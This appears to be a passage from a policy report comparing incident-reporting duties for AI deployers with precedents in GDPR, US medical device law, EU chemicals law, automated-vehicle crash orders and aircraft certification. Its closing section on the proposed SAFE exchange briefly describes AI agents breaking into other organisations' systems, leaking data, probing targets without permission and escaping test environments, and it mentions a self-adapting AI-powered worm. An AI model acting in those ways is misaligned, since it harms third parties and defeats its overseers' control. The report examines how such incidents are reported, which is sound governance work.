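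The GDPR also has a reporting chain. Under Article 33, a processor that discovers a personal data breach must notify the controller without undue delay. The controller must then notify the data protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The controller must also document every breach, including those it does not report. If hackers copied triage conversations from the software firm's servers, the firm would tell the hospital and the hospital would tell the authority.

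The processor does not have to judge how serious the breach is. A supplier can see which files someone copied but does not know which patients would suffer if their diagnoses became public, so the hospital, which knows the patients, is better placed to judge the harm. The AI Act instead gives the main reporting duty to the software firm, which is sensible for its purpose because that firm knows the product.

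### Autonomy, context and tools

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that training-compute thresholds like the Act's cannot account for AI agents. They think it would be more effective to judge risk by functional criteria, namely autonomy, deployment context and tool use. They also want incident reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain, because developers of open-weight models cannot easily observe what happens to copies of their models.

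Matias and Zhang base part of their case on how widely agents have spread. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Matias and Zhang also cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices.

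The worm shows that a dangerous system can run without the original developer seeing any of it. It is weaker evidence for reporting duties, because anyone who released such a worm would be unlikely to report it, and the organisations it infected would mostly be dealing with a cyberattack, which other laws already cover. The figures on agents are stronger evidence for those duties, because ordinary firms run those agents and could report what went wrong.

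Considering deployment context also brings back part of the sector test, because an agent that rearranges appointments can do far more harm in an emergency department than at a hairdresser's. The proposal therefore already combines sector and capability tests. To apply it, a regulator would have to turn its criteria into questions that a firm can answer. The following table does this and adds ideas from the controller test, the AI Act's rule on logs and CIRCIA. The specific limits are only illustrations.

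| Question | A version that a firm could answer | Duty that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system act without approval? | Can it pay, send messages, run code or change records without a person approving each action? | Record its actions |
| What happens if it is wrong? | Could one error injure someone, or cost them money or a legal right, before anyone corrects it? | Report serious harm |
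| Who decides what it is for? | Which firm chose the task and the people it affects? | Make that report |
| Who can stop it? | Which firm can switch it off or withdraw its permissions within an hour? | Stop it and warn other users |
| Who holds the logs? | Which firm can retrieve or delete the record of a particular case? | Preserve the record |
| How many people does it reach? | How many people did the product affect last year, across all customers? | Above a set number, report regularly |

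The answers will often be different firms. The hospital can stop using the triage assistant on its own wards, the software firm can withdraw it from every hospital, and a host can shut down the underlying model for everyone. A law that assigned every duty to whichever firm "controls" the system would ignore these differences.

The last question is a better guide to the consequences of an incident than company size. CISA uses size as a rough guide, reasoning that a cyberattack on a national pharmacy chain will usually do more harm than one on an independent pharmacy. Size is less reliable for AI, because a company with five employees can run a chatbot with a million users.

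### Four firms under each test

Four cases illustrate the differences. The hospital uses the triage assistant for 50,000 patients a year, and a nurse accepts or overrides every rating. A large consumer lender has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans and repayments but cannot assess or approve applications. A bicycle shop with three employees has an agent that orders parts and pays suppliers up to €2,000 without human approval. A national clothing retailer uses an AI system to summarise product reviews for its buyers.

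The industry column applies CIRCIA's proposed criteria to AI incidents to determine which firms would have to report them. The next column uses only autonomy and tool use, and the last uses all six questions.

| Firm and system | Listed use (Annex III) | Industry and size | Autonomy and tools alone | All six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, triage assistant | Yes | Yes | No, because a nurse approves each rating | Yes, because an error could be fatal |
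| Lender, customer chatbot | No | Yes | Unclear: nobody checks its answers, but it has no tools | Yes, for answers that cost customers money |
| Bicycle shop, payment agent | No | No, because the shop is too small | Yes | Light duties for the shop, more for the agent's supplier |
| Clothing retailer, summariser | No | Yes | No | No |

Relying on autonomy and tools alone causes the most serious mistake in the table. The triage assistant falls out of scope because of the nurse's approval, although it is the only one of the four systems that could easily contribute to a death. This is a good reason to keep deployment context among the criteria, as Matias and Zhang do.

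Annex III covers the hospital's use of AI but not the lender's, because the lender's chatbot does not assess anyone's creditworthiness. Yet if the chatbot wrongly told 3,000 customers they could skip a payment without penalty, and the lender then recorded them all as being in default, those customers could lose access to credit for years.

The industry test covers the lender but also the retailer's summariser, which can hardly hurt anyone. Including the summariser may not matter much, since a harmless system produces no incidents to report, but the retailer would still have to train staff and write procedures for a report it will probably never make. The test also leaves out the payment agent, which is a worse error because thousands of small shops may use the same product.

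If a shop's AI agent pays a forged invoice for €1,800, the shop's owner bears the loss, and the state has little reason to demand a report. But if the agent's supplier serves 20,000 shops and a fraudster has found an invoice format that fools the agent every time, the state should be told. The shop could keep the invoice and tell the supplier, which would then report the pattern. This works only if the law measures reach across all the shops that use the product, because each shop's own figure will always be small.

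Summarisers can also cause harm. The false diabetes diagnosis described earlier came from a tool that summarised medical documents. If the retailer began to sell children's cots and used its summariser on safety complaints, a missing sentence could hide a fault that traps infants. The software and the industry would be the same, and the new use would probably still be absent from Annex III, so only asking about the consequences of an error would reveal the change in risk.

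### Vagueness, gaming and cost

Data protection law offers evidence that functional tests are harder to apply than lists. National Law Review, discussing the EDPB's draft guidelines, observes that the line between controller and processor is often unclear. The draft came a decade after regulators first issued guidance on the two terms. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, complained in its *Response to EDPB consultation on draft Guidelines* that the draft did not make clear when two firms are joint controllers. The association has an interest, since its members would bear the resulting duties, but the complaint is reasonable. A Düsseldorf court first ruled against Fashion ID in March 2016, and the CJEU did not rule on the firm's status as a controller until July 2019. A small firm subject to a functional test for AI duties would need to know much sooner whether it must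 keep its logs.

Presumptions would remove much of this uncertainty. According to the EDPB, the law can designate a controller directly, and some kinds of processing naturally go with a role, as keeping staff records does with being an employer. An AI law could similarly presume that a system acts autonomously if it has payment credentials or permission to change records. A firm could rebut this by showing that a person approves each action. The bicycle shop would then only need to check the agent's settings. The law could also presume that an error in any use listed in Annex III is serious unless the firm proves otherwise.

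Firms could try to escape an autonomy test by adding an approval button. An employee who approves 600 payments an hour has six seconds for each, which is not enough to check an invoice. A regulator could disregard approvals unless the employee has the time and information to refuse, and could ask how often employees do refuse. Rare refusals might mean that employees aren't checking or that the system seldom makes mistakes, so planting a few false invoices would be a better way to test whether employees catch errors.

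A supplier might also write into its contract that the customer controls the agent. However, a German state data protection authority advises that a controller cannot avoid responsibility through contract wording that does not match the facts, according to a summary in Fox Rothschild's *EDPB Controller-Processor Guidelines*. Control can be hard to assign on the facts too, because a small customer may choose a product without having any say in how it works. McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, asked the EDPB to clarify how much technology suppliers influence purposes and means, especially where there is a clear imbalance of power. The bicycle shop decides to let an agent pay its bills, but the supplier decides how the agent recognises a genuine bill. Limiting each firm's duties to the operations it determines, as in *Fashion ID*, would at least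 keep the shop from answering for the supplier's design.

The most persistent objection to basing duties on what an AI system can do is that firms would have to assess themselves even if they turned out to have no duties. The United States has about 8 million employers. If each spent an hour on a questionnaire, the total would be 8 million hours, about 25 times as much as if only the 316,000 entities under CIRCIA did so. Firms would also have to repeat the assessment whenever they gave an agent a new permission.

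The firm that builds the product could do most of this work once for all its customers. A label might state that the agent can make payments, that the supplier keeps the logs for a year, and that the customer must report errors to a given address. A customer would have to reassess its system only if it changed the standard settings. A safe harbour could then protect a customer from a fine for misclassifying its system if it relied on the label in good faith. It should not protect a customer that knew of an injury and failed to report it, or a builder that labelled a dangerous product as harmless.

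A regulator could avoid self-assessment by naming the firms that have duties. CISA considered doing this with an existing government list of infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic. It decided against it partly because firms might stop making the nominations that help the government compile the list if being listed brought legal duties. Annual updates would also have left firms unsure whether they would have duties the following year. An AI rule based on annual user numbers would create the same uncertainty, which a regulator could reduce by keeping a product in scope for two or three years after its numbers fall.

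Hybrid tests are probably the most practical, and CIRCIA's proposed rule already combines size and sector criteria. Many participants at the town halls wanted to drop the size test. CISA had calculated that it could do so with little change in coverage, but it would have had to replace that single threshold with new criteria for at least five sectors or subsectors. An AI law could also combine two tests, using a list of sectors or uses for obvious cases, such as the hospital, and a few functional triggers for systems like the lender's chatbot and the payment agent.

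Firms would then have two sets of rules to check, and some would fall under both, though one kind of report might be enough. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) discusses separate reporting systems for different industries or parts of the supply chain, and a common reporting standard that could connect them. The hospital could report to its health regulator and the agent's supplier to an AI authority, using a shared format that lets either body recognise when both reports concern the same faulty model.

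## What happened when other industries placed reporting duties on users and modifiers?

Since the early 1990s, US law has required hospitals to report deaths and injuries involving medical devices. The supply chain resembles the triage assistant's, with a maker, a distributor and a hospital. Government auditors measured how well the reporting duty worked. Other examples include European chemicals law, a US order on automated vehicles and the certification of aircraft modifications, but there is less evidence on compliance in those cases.

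### Why Congress made hospitals report

Since 1984, medical device makers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals at first had no such duty. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed a representative sample of community hospitals about problems with ten types of device in 1984. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) found that 99% of the problems never reached the FDA. Hospitals did not report about half of the problems to anyone outside, and they made 83% of their outside reports orally.

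Hospitals were no more likely to report a device problem when it had injured a patient, and they told an outside organisation about fewer than half of these cases. They were more likely to report a problem if the device was under warranty or a service contract, or if the maker, rather than their own staff, seemed to be at fault. A hospital with an AI triage assistant would have similar motives. It would probably complain about an outage within the hour, but reporting a wrong rating that a nurse had accepted could expose the hospital to blame.

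GAO expected the makers' reporting duty to have little effect, because makers cannot report problems that hospitals never mention to them. Also, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), only about a quarter of the makers that the FDA expected to report did so in any given year after 1985.

Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which extended reporting duties to distributors and to "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) describes the duties as they stood in 1996.

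| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| User facility | Death | FDA, and the maker if known | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injury or illness | Maker; FDA only if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
| User facility | Summary of its reports | FDA | Twice a year |
| Distributor | Death, serious injury or malfunction | FDA and maker | 10 working days |
| Maker | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
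| Maker | Event that calls for urgent remedial action | FDA | 5 working days |

A facility had to report once it had information that "reasonably suggests" a device caused or contributed to the harm, even without proof. It did not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, although the FDA encouraged it to tell the maker. The twice-yearly summary let the FDA check whether makers had forwarded the injury reports they received from hospitals.

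### How well hospitals complied

The Congressional Budget Office predicted that the new duty would bring the FDA about 40,000 extra reports a year. In fiscal years 1992 to 1995, user facilities sent about 3,200 a year, or 8% of the predicted number. GAO also found serious problems with those reports.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Required death and injury reports that took longer than 10 days | 746 of 1,875 (40%) |
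| Reporting facilities that omitted the twice-yearly summary | 713 of 2,075 (34%) |
| Reports with no information on what happened to the patient | 5,865 of about 12,700 (46%) |
| Reports that did not name the type of device | 1,367 of about 12,700 (11%) |
| Reports that the law did not require | At least 7,266 of 12,688 (57%) |
| Facilities in a three-state survey that knew of the duty in 1993 | 46% of 468 |
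| Facilities whose written procedures matched the FDA's guidance | 9 of 119 |

Hospitals therefore sent too few of the reports the law required and many that were not required. Most of the unnecessary reports described malfunctions, or injuries that hospitals should have reported only to the maker. These reports can still contain useful safety data, but each one took up an analyst's time.

Makers reported 5,976 deaths to the FDA over the four years, while user facilities reported 978. The gap of almost 5,000 overstates the number of missing reports, because the two groups followed different rules. Makers had to forward every report from a health professional, even if they knew their device was not responsible, but a hospital had to report only if it believed the device had contributed, and its doctors could often rule that out. An FDA official called the gap a gross estimate. The FDA's review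 of 1993 still concluded that there was "obviously gross underreporting or misunderstanding" by user facilities.

These figures come from a period when the government had barely implemented the duty. The FDA published its final rule in December 1995, four years after the statutory deadline, and the rule took effect in July 1996. Until then, hospitals had to follow the statute but not the detailed guidance on training and procedures, which the FDA had mailed to more than 150,000 facilities and individuals. An official thought that hospitals had lost the guidance, sent it to the wrong department or thrown it away, and that departing staff had not told their replacements about it. The agency also had few investigators for more than 70,000 regulated facilities. The figures are therefore evidence of how badly a new duty can perform without enforcement, but only weak evidence of what a well-run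 one could achieve.

Makers' reports rose over the same period, from about 75,200 in fiscal years 1987–1990 to 282,700 in the next four years. Hospitals may have contributed by telling makers about more injuries, but nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the new duty. Nearly a third of the makers' reports from 1992 to 1994 concerned silicone breast implants, and until 1996 the FDA did not require makers to say where a report had originated.

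### What the FDA did with the reports

The extra reports overwhelmed the FDA. It gave priority to reports of deaths and serious injuries, and between March 1994 and April 1995 it built up a backlog of about 48,900 malfunction reports, the kind most likely to give warning before anyone was hurt. Many did not enter its database until 1996. The FDA said it had screened them for immediate hazards, but analysts could not search them for patterns.

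Hospitals also heard little about the results. GAO picked 30 events that makers had learned of from user facilities, and the files for 29 of them recorded neither a final cause nor a corrective action. A hospital executive in New Jersey told GAO he was disappointed not to have a searchable database to consult when buying devices. Hospitals have little reason to spend nurses' time on further reports if they never learn whether earlier ones made a difference.

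Some reports did prevent harm. The FDA linked a quarter of its classified recalls from 1985 to 1995 to adverse event reports. In one case, a dialysis nurse reported that eight patients had fallen ill with symptoms such as severely low blood pressure, and three of them died. Investigators found that aluminium had leached from a pump into the dialysis solution, and the FDA warned other clinics. The fault arose only when the pump and solution were used together, so it was easier to discover in a clinic that used both. Similarly, the hospital may be the only one to notice that the triage assistant fails when it reads notes from a particular record system.

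In another case, a child plugged the loose wires of an infant's breathing monitor into a power cord and electrocuted the infant. The FDA wrote to 31 makers of similar monitors, and each one either changed its design or explained why its product was safe. So a report about one product can help the customers of many other firms, if the authority knows which products share the weakness.

### Why the 1997 reform dropped distributors

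In 1986, GAO recommended that independent distributors report problems to manufacturers. Congress later required distributors to report, but seven years after that, a Senate committee proposed ending the requirement. *Senate Report 105-43* gives two reasons: distributors' reports duplicated those from manufacturers and hospitals, and when the committee asked, the FDA could not confirm that it tracked distributors' reports or acted on them.

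The resulting statute, U.S. Congress' *105th Congress Public Law 115*, ended distributor reporting but still required distributors to keep records and show them to the FDA on request. This division is sensible because a wholesaler rarely sees a patient but knows which hospitals bought a faulty pump. EU food law similarly requires each business to be able to identify its supplier and its business customers. Williams and colleagues suggest borrowing this rule for AI by making firms record which original model they used and how they modified it.

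A company that only resells an AI product resembles a device distributor, and a duty to keep customer lists may be enough for it. The failure of distributor reporting is a poor argument for exempting companies that host the model, because a host processes every request, whereas a distributor ships sealed boxes.

The 1997 law also addressed hospitals' fear of liability. FDA (1997) told user facilities that a report was not necessarily an admission that the device had malfunctioned or caused harm. The law restricted when the FDA could reveal which facility had reported. These protections are weaker than the immunity that aviation offers some voluntary reporters, and they would not stop a patient from suing over the injury itself.

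### A sample of hospitals instead of all of them

Congress also told the FDA to plan a "sentinel" system, in which only a representative subset of user facilities would report. All facilities would still have to report during the planning stage, but those outside the subset would no longer have to once the new system was fully running. In 1986, GAO had already recommended exploring a voluntary sample of hospitals.

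The FDA reasoned that a smaller group would be easier to train and give feedback to. It hired a contractor to run a trial, which 19 hospitals and 6 nursing homes had joined by autumn 1997. Staff attended workshops and received a video and a manual on recognising device problems. The contractor collected copies of all their mandatory and voluntary reports and removed identifying details. The FDA acknowledged that so few facilities would allow only limited statistical comparison.

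GAO recorded a dispute over sampling. The Emergency Care Research Institute, a non-profit that ran its own device reporting system, argued that sampling would cut duplication and free analysts to investigate. Electrical equipment makers replied that hospitals differ too much, and that regulators might wrongly apply a finding about one device to others of the same type. A safety coordinator at a Boston hospital predicted that hospitals would stop reporting if the law no longer required it. GAO itself worried about devices that few hospitals use.

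Rare faults are the main difficulty because a small sample will probably miss them. Suppose the sample covers 1% of hospital activity, injuries are spread evenly, and every sampled hospital reports every injury. If a fault injures 300 people a year nationally, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, but if it injures only five, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. Sampling therefore suits a triage assistant used at hundreds of hospitals much better than a specialist tool used at three.

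The general reporting duty has remained in place. The FDA later set up MedSun, a network of trained hospitals that supplements universal reporting. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025) still lists device user facilities among those that must report.

Gailmard and colleagues reviewed the design of 11 US reporting systems and suggest a hybrid for AI. Core developers would have to report, because they have the most technical insight, while downstream firms and users could report voluntarily. Mandatory reports would at first cover only a narrow set of severe events. The device figures support starting with a narrow set, since hospitals struggled with the broader one, but they are also evidence against making all downstream reporting voluntary. When hospitals had no duty to report, about 1% of problems reached the FDA, and makers did not know about many of the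 rest.

### Which lessons from devices apply to AI

Most human causes of under-reporting would also apply to AI. A nurse has to recognise that the assistant may have contributed to the harm, know that the hospital has a duty to report, and find time to write the report. An AI product could make the last two steps easier, because the software firm can put a report button on the rating screen and attach the prompt, output and version number automatically. Such a button could have prevented many of the incomplete reports the FDA received. It would not help the nurse recognise the assistant's possible role, or solve the problem of a hospital that prefers not to know about the harm.

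AI systems are harder to identify than devices. An infusion pump has a model number and a lot number, and it stays the same until someone repairs it. The triage assistant can keep its name while the software firm rewrites the prompt and a host replaces the model. Between January 1990 and June 1995, the FDA received 102 reports of people trapped in hospital bed rails, 68 of whom died. It could combine these reports because beds change slowly. Five years of reports on an AI assistant might cover dozens of versions, and an analyst could not tell an old fault from a new one unless each report included the version.

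An FDA official described a typical case in which a disposable device fails and the hospital throws it away before the maker can examine it. Deleting a prompt destroys evidence in the same way. With digital records, however, the hospital can send the software firm an exact copy and keep its own, though the copy does not preserve the model itself.

A hospital usually knows who made a pump because the name is on the label, but with an AI product it may know only the software firm. The device rules required hospitals to send injury reports to the FDA when the maker was unknown, and a similar fallback would suit a deployer that cannot tell which company's model it is using.

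### Chemicals: assess any use the supplier did not cover

The EU's main chemicals regulation, REACH, adopted in 2006, has an unusually clear functional test for users. Suppliers of hazardous chemicals generally have to provide a safety data sheet. For many substances, the sheet comes with exposure scenarios, which describe the conditions for safe use, such as ventilation, protective equipment and duration of exposure. A "downstream user" is a firm that uses the chemical in its industrial or professional work. Whatever its industry, its main assessment duty depends on whether its use stays within the supplier's conditions.

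If the use falls outside them, the firm can ask the supplier to cover it. Otherwise, Article 37 normally requires the firm to assess the risks itself and prepare its own chemical safety report. It must also notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The main exemptions from preparing the report apply if:

- the law does not require a safety data sheet for the substance, or does not require the supplier to prepare a chemical safety report;
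- the firm uses less than one tonne of the substance or mixture a year;
- the substance makes up less than a set concentration of a mixture;
- the firm applies conditions at least as protective as the supplier's;
- the firm uses the substance for product or process research and adequately controls the risks.

A firm that relies on the one-tonne or research exemption must still notify ECHA, so the regulator learns of some unusual uses even when nobody has to write a full assessment.

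Suppose the software firm's instructions said that the triage assistant was safe for adults if a nurse checked every rating. A hospital that followed them would have no assessment to do. If it used the assistant for children, or let ratings take effect automatically, it would have to ask the firm to cover the new use or test that use itself. This resembles the AI Act's test for substantial modification, which depends on what the original provider foresaw, but under REACH the user assesses only its own use and is not treated as the maker.

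REACH also makes it harder for a supplier to escape responsibility by forbidding a use. If a supplier has assessed a use and cannot support it for health or environmental reasons, it must give those reasons in writing to the customer and ECHA. Article 25 of the AI Act does not require a provider that rules out high-risk use to explain why. Requiring an explanation would help the hospital tell whether the provider knows of a danger or is only limiting its legal liability.

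Article 34 also requires anyone in the supply chain who has new information on a substance's hazardous properties to pass it to the next firm up, whatever the substance is used for. They must also pass on information that casts doubt on the safety measures in the data sheet, but only for uses the sheet covers. Distributors have to relay both kinds of information. Under a similar rule for AI, the hospital would have to tell the software firm about dangerous ratings even before anyone was injured, and the firm would have to tell the model developer if the model seemed to be at fault. That would fill the gap in the AI Act's reporting chain, which stops at the software firm.

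Compliance with the REACH assessment duty is hard to measure. A firm that has checked its use and found it within the supplier's conditions does not notify ECHA, and neither does a firm that never opened the data sheet. To tell them apart, an inspector has to compare the sheet with how each firm actually uses the substance. The device regime was easier to audit because hospitals and manufacturers both had to report deaths, and GAO could compare the two totals. An AI law based on the supplier's conditions could require each deployer to keep a dated, one-page record of its check, even if the check showed that no assessment was needed.

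Two features of chemicals regulation are hard to apply to foundation models. A substance has the same boiling point and toxicity in every drum, and a factory can measure how much of it is in the air. Safe conditions of use are harder to state for a foundation model, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can alter its answers. If the supplier specifies only "use with appropriate oversight", almost every use will seem to comply. The one-tonne exemption also has no natural equivalent, because a few hundred triage ratings can be more dangerous than a million product summaries. It would be better to base exemptions on both the number of people at risk and the severity of an error.

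### Automated vehicles: everyone reports the same crash

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) puts the number of recipients at 108, including carmakers, ride-hailing services, and robotics, electronics and software companies. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to the manufacturers and operators on an attached list, so companies do not have to work out whether they are covered.

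The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving while engaged, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed but must be supervised by a human driver. A crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company therefore does not have to decide whether the system caused the crash, a judgement that hospitals found difficult and that still complicates the AI Act.

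This rule works because crashes are rare, sudden and usually obvious. An emergency department cannot copy it directly. Many seriously ill patients die whatever rating the assistant gives them, so a duty to report every death within a day of a rating would produce mostly irrelevant reports. A narrower rule might work, in which the hospital reports every patient whom the assistant rated as routine but who needed intensive care within 24 hours. A computer could find those cases without anyone having to admit a mistake.

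The order originally required many reports within 24 hours. The amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 extended this to five days. It also narrowed the duty for Level 2 cars. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, companies no longer have to report a crash just because the car had to be towed. They must still report if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. NHTSA kept the towing criterion for automated driving systems.

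If a driver-assisted car hits a barrier and needs towing but nobody is hurt and no air bag deploys, the crash no longer appears in the data, though the same crash by a robotaxi still does. A fall in Level 2 reports after June 2025 would therefore be weak evidence that those cars had become safer. According to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let companies develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process. Consumer Reports welcomed the programme's survival but thought the agency had missed a chance to tackle under-reporting. Both may be right, because tows without injury are a useful sign of danger across thousands of cars, even though any single one is a weak sign.

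Because makers and operators must both report crashes, one crash can produce several reports. NHTSA uses the latest version of each company's report for its charts, but it warns that duplicates remain when it lacks the information to match reports from different companies. It also leaves out reports that do not specify which type of automation was in use, and says it is working with companies to correct them. Duplicate reports can still help investigators, because differences between the maker's and the operator's accounts show what to look into.

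The data are also uneven because a maker whose cars transmit data after a crash will learn of far more crashes than one that waits for a customer or the police to call. The better-informed company can then look more dangerous. The same could happen with AI if a hosted product logs every failure while a rival that runs on customers' own servers logs none.

Companies do not always report fully or on time. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla over crash reports that had arrived months late. These cases show that a regulator needs other evidence, such as video or police records, to check what companies report, though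 they do not establish how often companies comply.

Matching reports will be harder for AI than for cars. Each car has a unique identification number, and a crash has a time and a place. If a hospital reports an injury and the software firm reports a faulty prompt, the two reports may contain nothing to show that they concern the same case. The AI Act already allows an incomplete first report, and NHTSA's rule requiring an update within a month of learning something materially new would be easy to apply to AI.

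### Aircraft: approve the modified whole

Aviation law places duties on modifiers before any incident occurs. In the United States and the EU, an aircraft design needs a type certificate, which confirms that it meets safety rules. According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to change another company's certified design, for example by fitting winglets to the wingtips to save fuel, must obtain a supplemental type certificate. It has to test and document how the change affects the aircraft's performance and safety, and show that the new part is compatible with the original design.

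A minor change has no appreciable effect on features such as weight, balance, structural strength or reliability. Major changes need closer review, and a fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate. Medicines regulators in the EU and UK similarly let companies make small manufacturing changes by notifying the authority, but require prior approval for major ones.

The most useful idea for AI is to test the modified system as a whole. A foundation model may pass its developer's tests, and the hospital's record system may work correctly, but the assistant that connects them may still send the wrong patient's history. The software firm could keep a fixed set of difficult triage cases and rerun it on the complete product whenever it changed the model, the prompt or a connection. The results would also give investigators a baseline if a patient was later harmed.

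The certificate itself would be difficult to copy. It depends on having a stable, documented original to compare the modification against, and most foundation models have no equivalent of a type certificate. Aircraft often fly for decades, so a lengthy approval can be worthwhile, but a software firm may change its prompt every week. Engineers can also estimate how a heavier part will affect an aircraft's balance. With a language model, one new sentence in the system prompt can change thousands of ratings, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is minor, and only test results can show that.

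## Who should report to whom, and what should a report contain?

Under the American device rules, hospitals sent some reports straight to the regulator and others through the maker. Lawmakers can choose between the same routes for AI. They can also let people report to an independent body that neither sells nor regulates the product.

### Four routes for the same news

The table follows the news that the triage assistant rated a man with chest pain as routine before his cardiac arrest.

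| Route | Speed | Information lost | Duplicate reports | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital to software firm, then firm to authority | Slow, because each firm takes its own time | Whatever the firm leaves out of the hospital's account | Few | The firm whose product may be at fault decides what the authority hears |
| Hospital directly to authority | Fast | System prompt, scaffolding and other hospitals' cases | Few for one case | The hospital may blame the product for a staffing problem |
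| Hospital to both at once | Fast first notice, slower technical account | Least | At least two for each case | Each may blame the other, but the authority can compare their accounts |
| Anyone to an independent body | Depends on the reporter | Technical records, unless the firms supply them | Most, because nurses, patients and firms may all report | Depends on who pays for and runs the body |

Reporting through the software firm is the slowest route. Even if both firms met the time limits in the EU AI Act and the Commission's draft guidance, the authority could hear of the cardiac arrest 16 days after the hospital identified it, compared with one day if the hospital reported directly. The account can also change along the way. If the hospital writes that the assistant ignored the man's chest pain, the firm might shorten this to "nurse accepted an incorrect rating", which is accurate but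 makes the error sound like hers.

If a hospital reports directly to the authority, the report keeps the hospital's own words but doesn't include the system prompt or complaints from other hospitals. Reporting to both the authority and the provider solves most of this problem, and it is roughly what the AI Act requires.

Extra reports can be worth collecting. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the reporting systems of the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Employees of the FAA's air traffic branch supplied 7% of all reports in the database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. In a separate study of an emergency department, staff reports identified the most new incidents,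 but reports from patients, families and risk managers also helped. A reporting system for AI incidents is unlikely to capture 91% of them, because a wrong rating is harder to notice than a bird strike.

### Separate channels for learning and punishment

Wei and Heim chose nine American industries with well-established reporting systems, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and dams. They used the literature on those industries and on AI governance to identify seven choices that define a reporting system: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, whether it covers hazards and near misses, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does next. They sorted existing systems by these choices. This shows which choices tend to go together in established systems, but not which would work best for AI, because they did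 not compare successful systems with failed ones.

Few of the systems combine learning from failures with holding firms accountable for them, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, while agencies without enforcement powers usually run those meant for learning. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could damage its own reputation.

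Their "gold standard" for voluntary reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina describes using it. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and Accascina mistook an order to stay out of restricted airspace for permission to enter and clipped its corner. The mistake had no serious consequences, but it could have been dangerous in busier skies. NASA protected the reporter's identity, and prompt reporting brought limited immunity. A nurse who had accepted a wrong rating without reading the notes might report the mistake to a body like that, but would be less likely to tell the hospital's regulator.

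Gailmard and colleagues put more emphasis on incentives. In their view, a vague or very broad duty can discourage reporting or bury the authority in poor reports, which is why they would keep the compulsory part narrow. They also list six things that a reporting system must specify. For the triage assistant, these might be:

- **Events:** a patient rated as routine needs intensive care within 24 hours.
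- **Information and process:** a shared online form, with logs kept for later inspection.
- **Reporters:** the hospital and the software firm must report; nurses and patients may.
- **Timeline:** a first notice within a day, and the technical cause later.
- **Sharing:** the health regulator sees the full report, and other hospitals see a summary.
- **Penalties and protections:** a fine for hiding an injury, but none for an honest early report that proves mistaken.

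### An exchange for incidents with AI agents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), an industry proposal from August 2026, would create an independent channel for reporting some AI incidents. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), it comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as an example and invites public comments on the draft.

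Members could include deployers, model developers, cloud companies and researchers. They would report cases where an AI system enters another organisation's systems without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it lacks permission. They would have to report these cases even if the AI system had apparently mistaken a real system for a simulation. They would also report certain near misses. A member would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days.

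The man's wrong rating would not qualify, because the assistant did not break into or leak anything, but an office agent opening another hospital's patient files would qualify. SAFE could help hospitals learn about security failures, but it would miss most harm to patients. It would also not replace a legal duty to report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes a continuing exchange of safety knowledge from a formal notice to a government body, and SAFE is mainly an exchange.

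SAFE also lacks two features that encourage pilots to report. Pilots report to NASA, a public agency, while Accascina notes that SAFE is built around its participating organisations, with governments as "non-controlling observers". Pilots also get limited immunity, but SAFE has no formal safe harbour, according to Axios. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies. But Cybersecurity Dive reported when the draft appeared that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had recently escaped test environments and hacked other companies, did not belong to the alliance.

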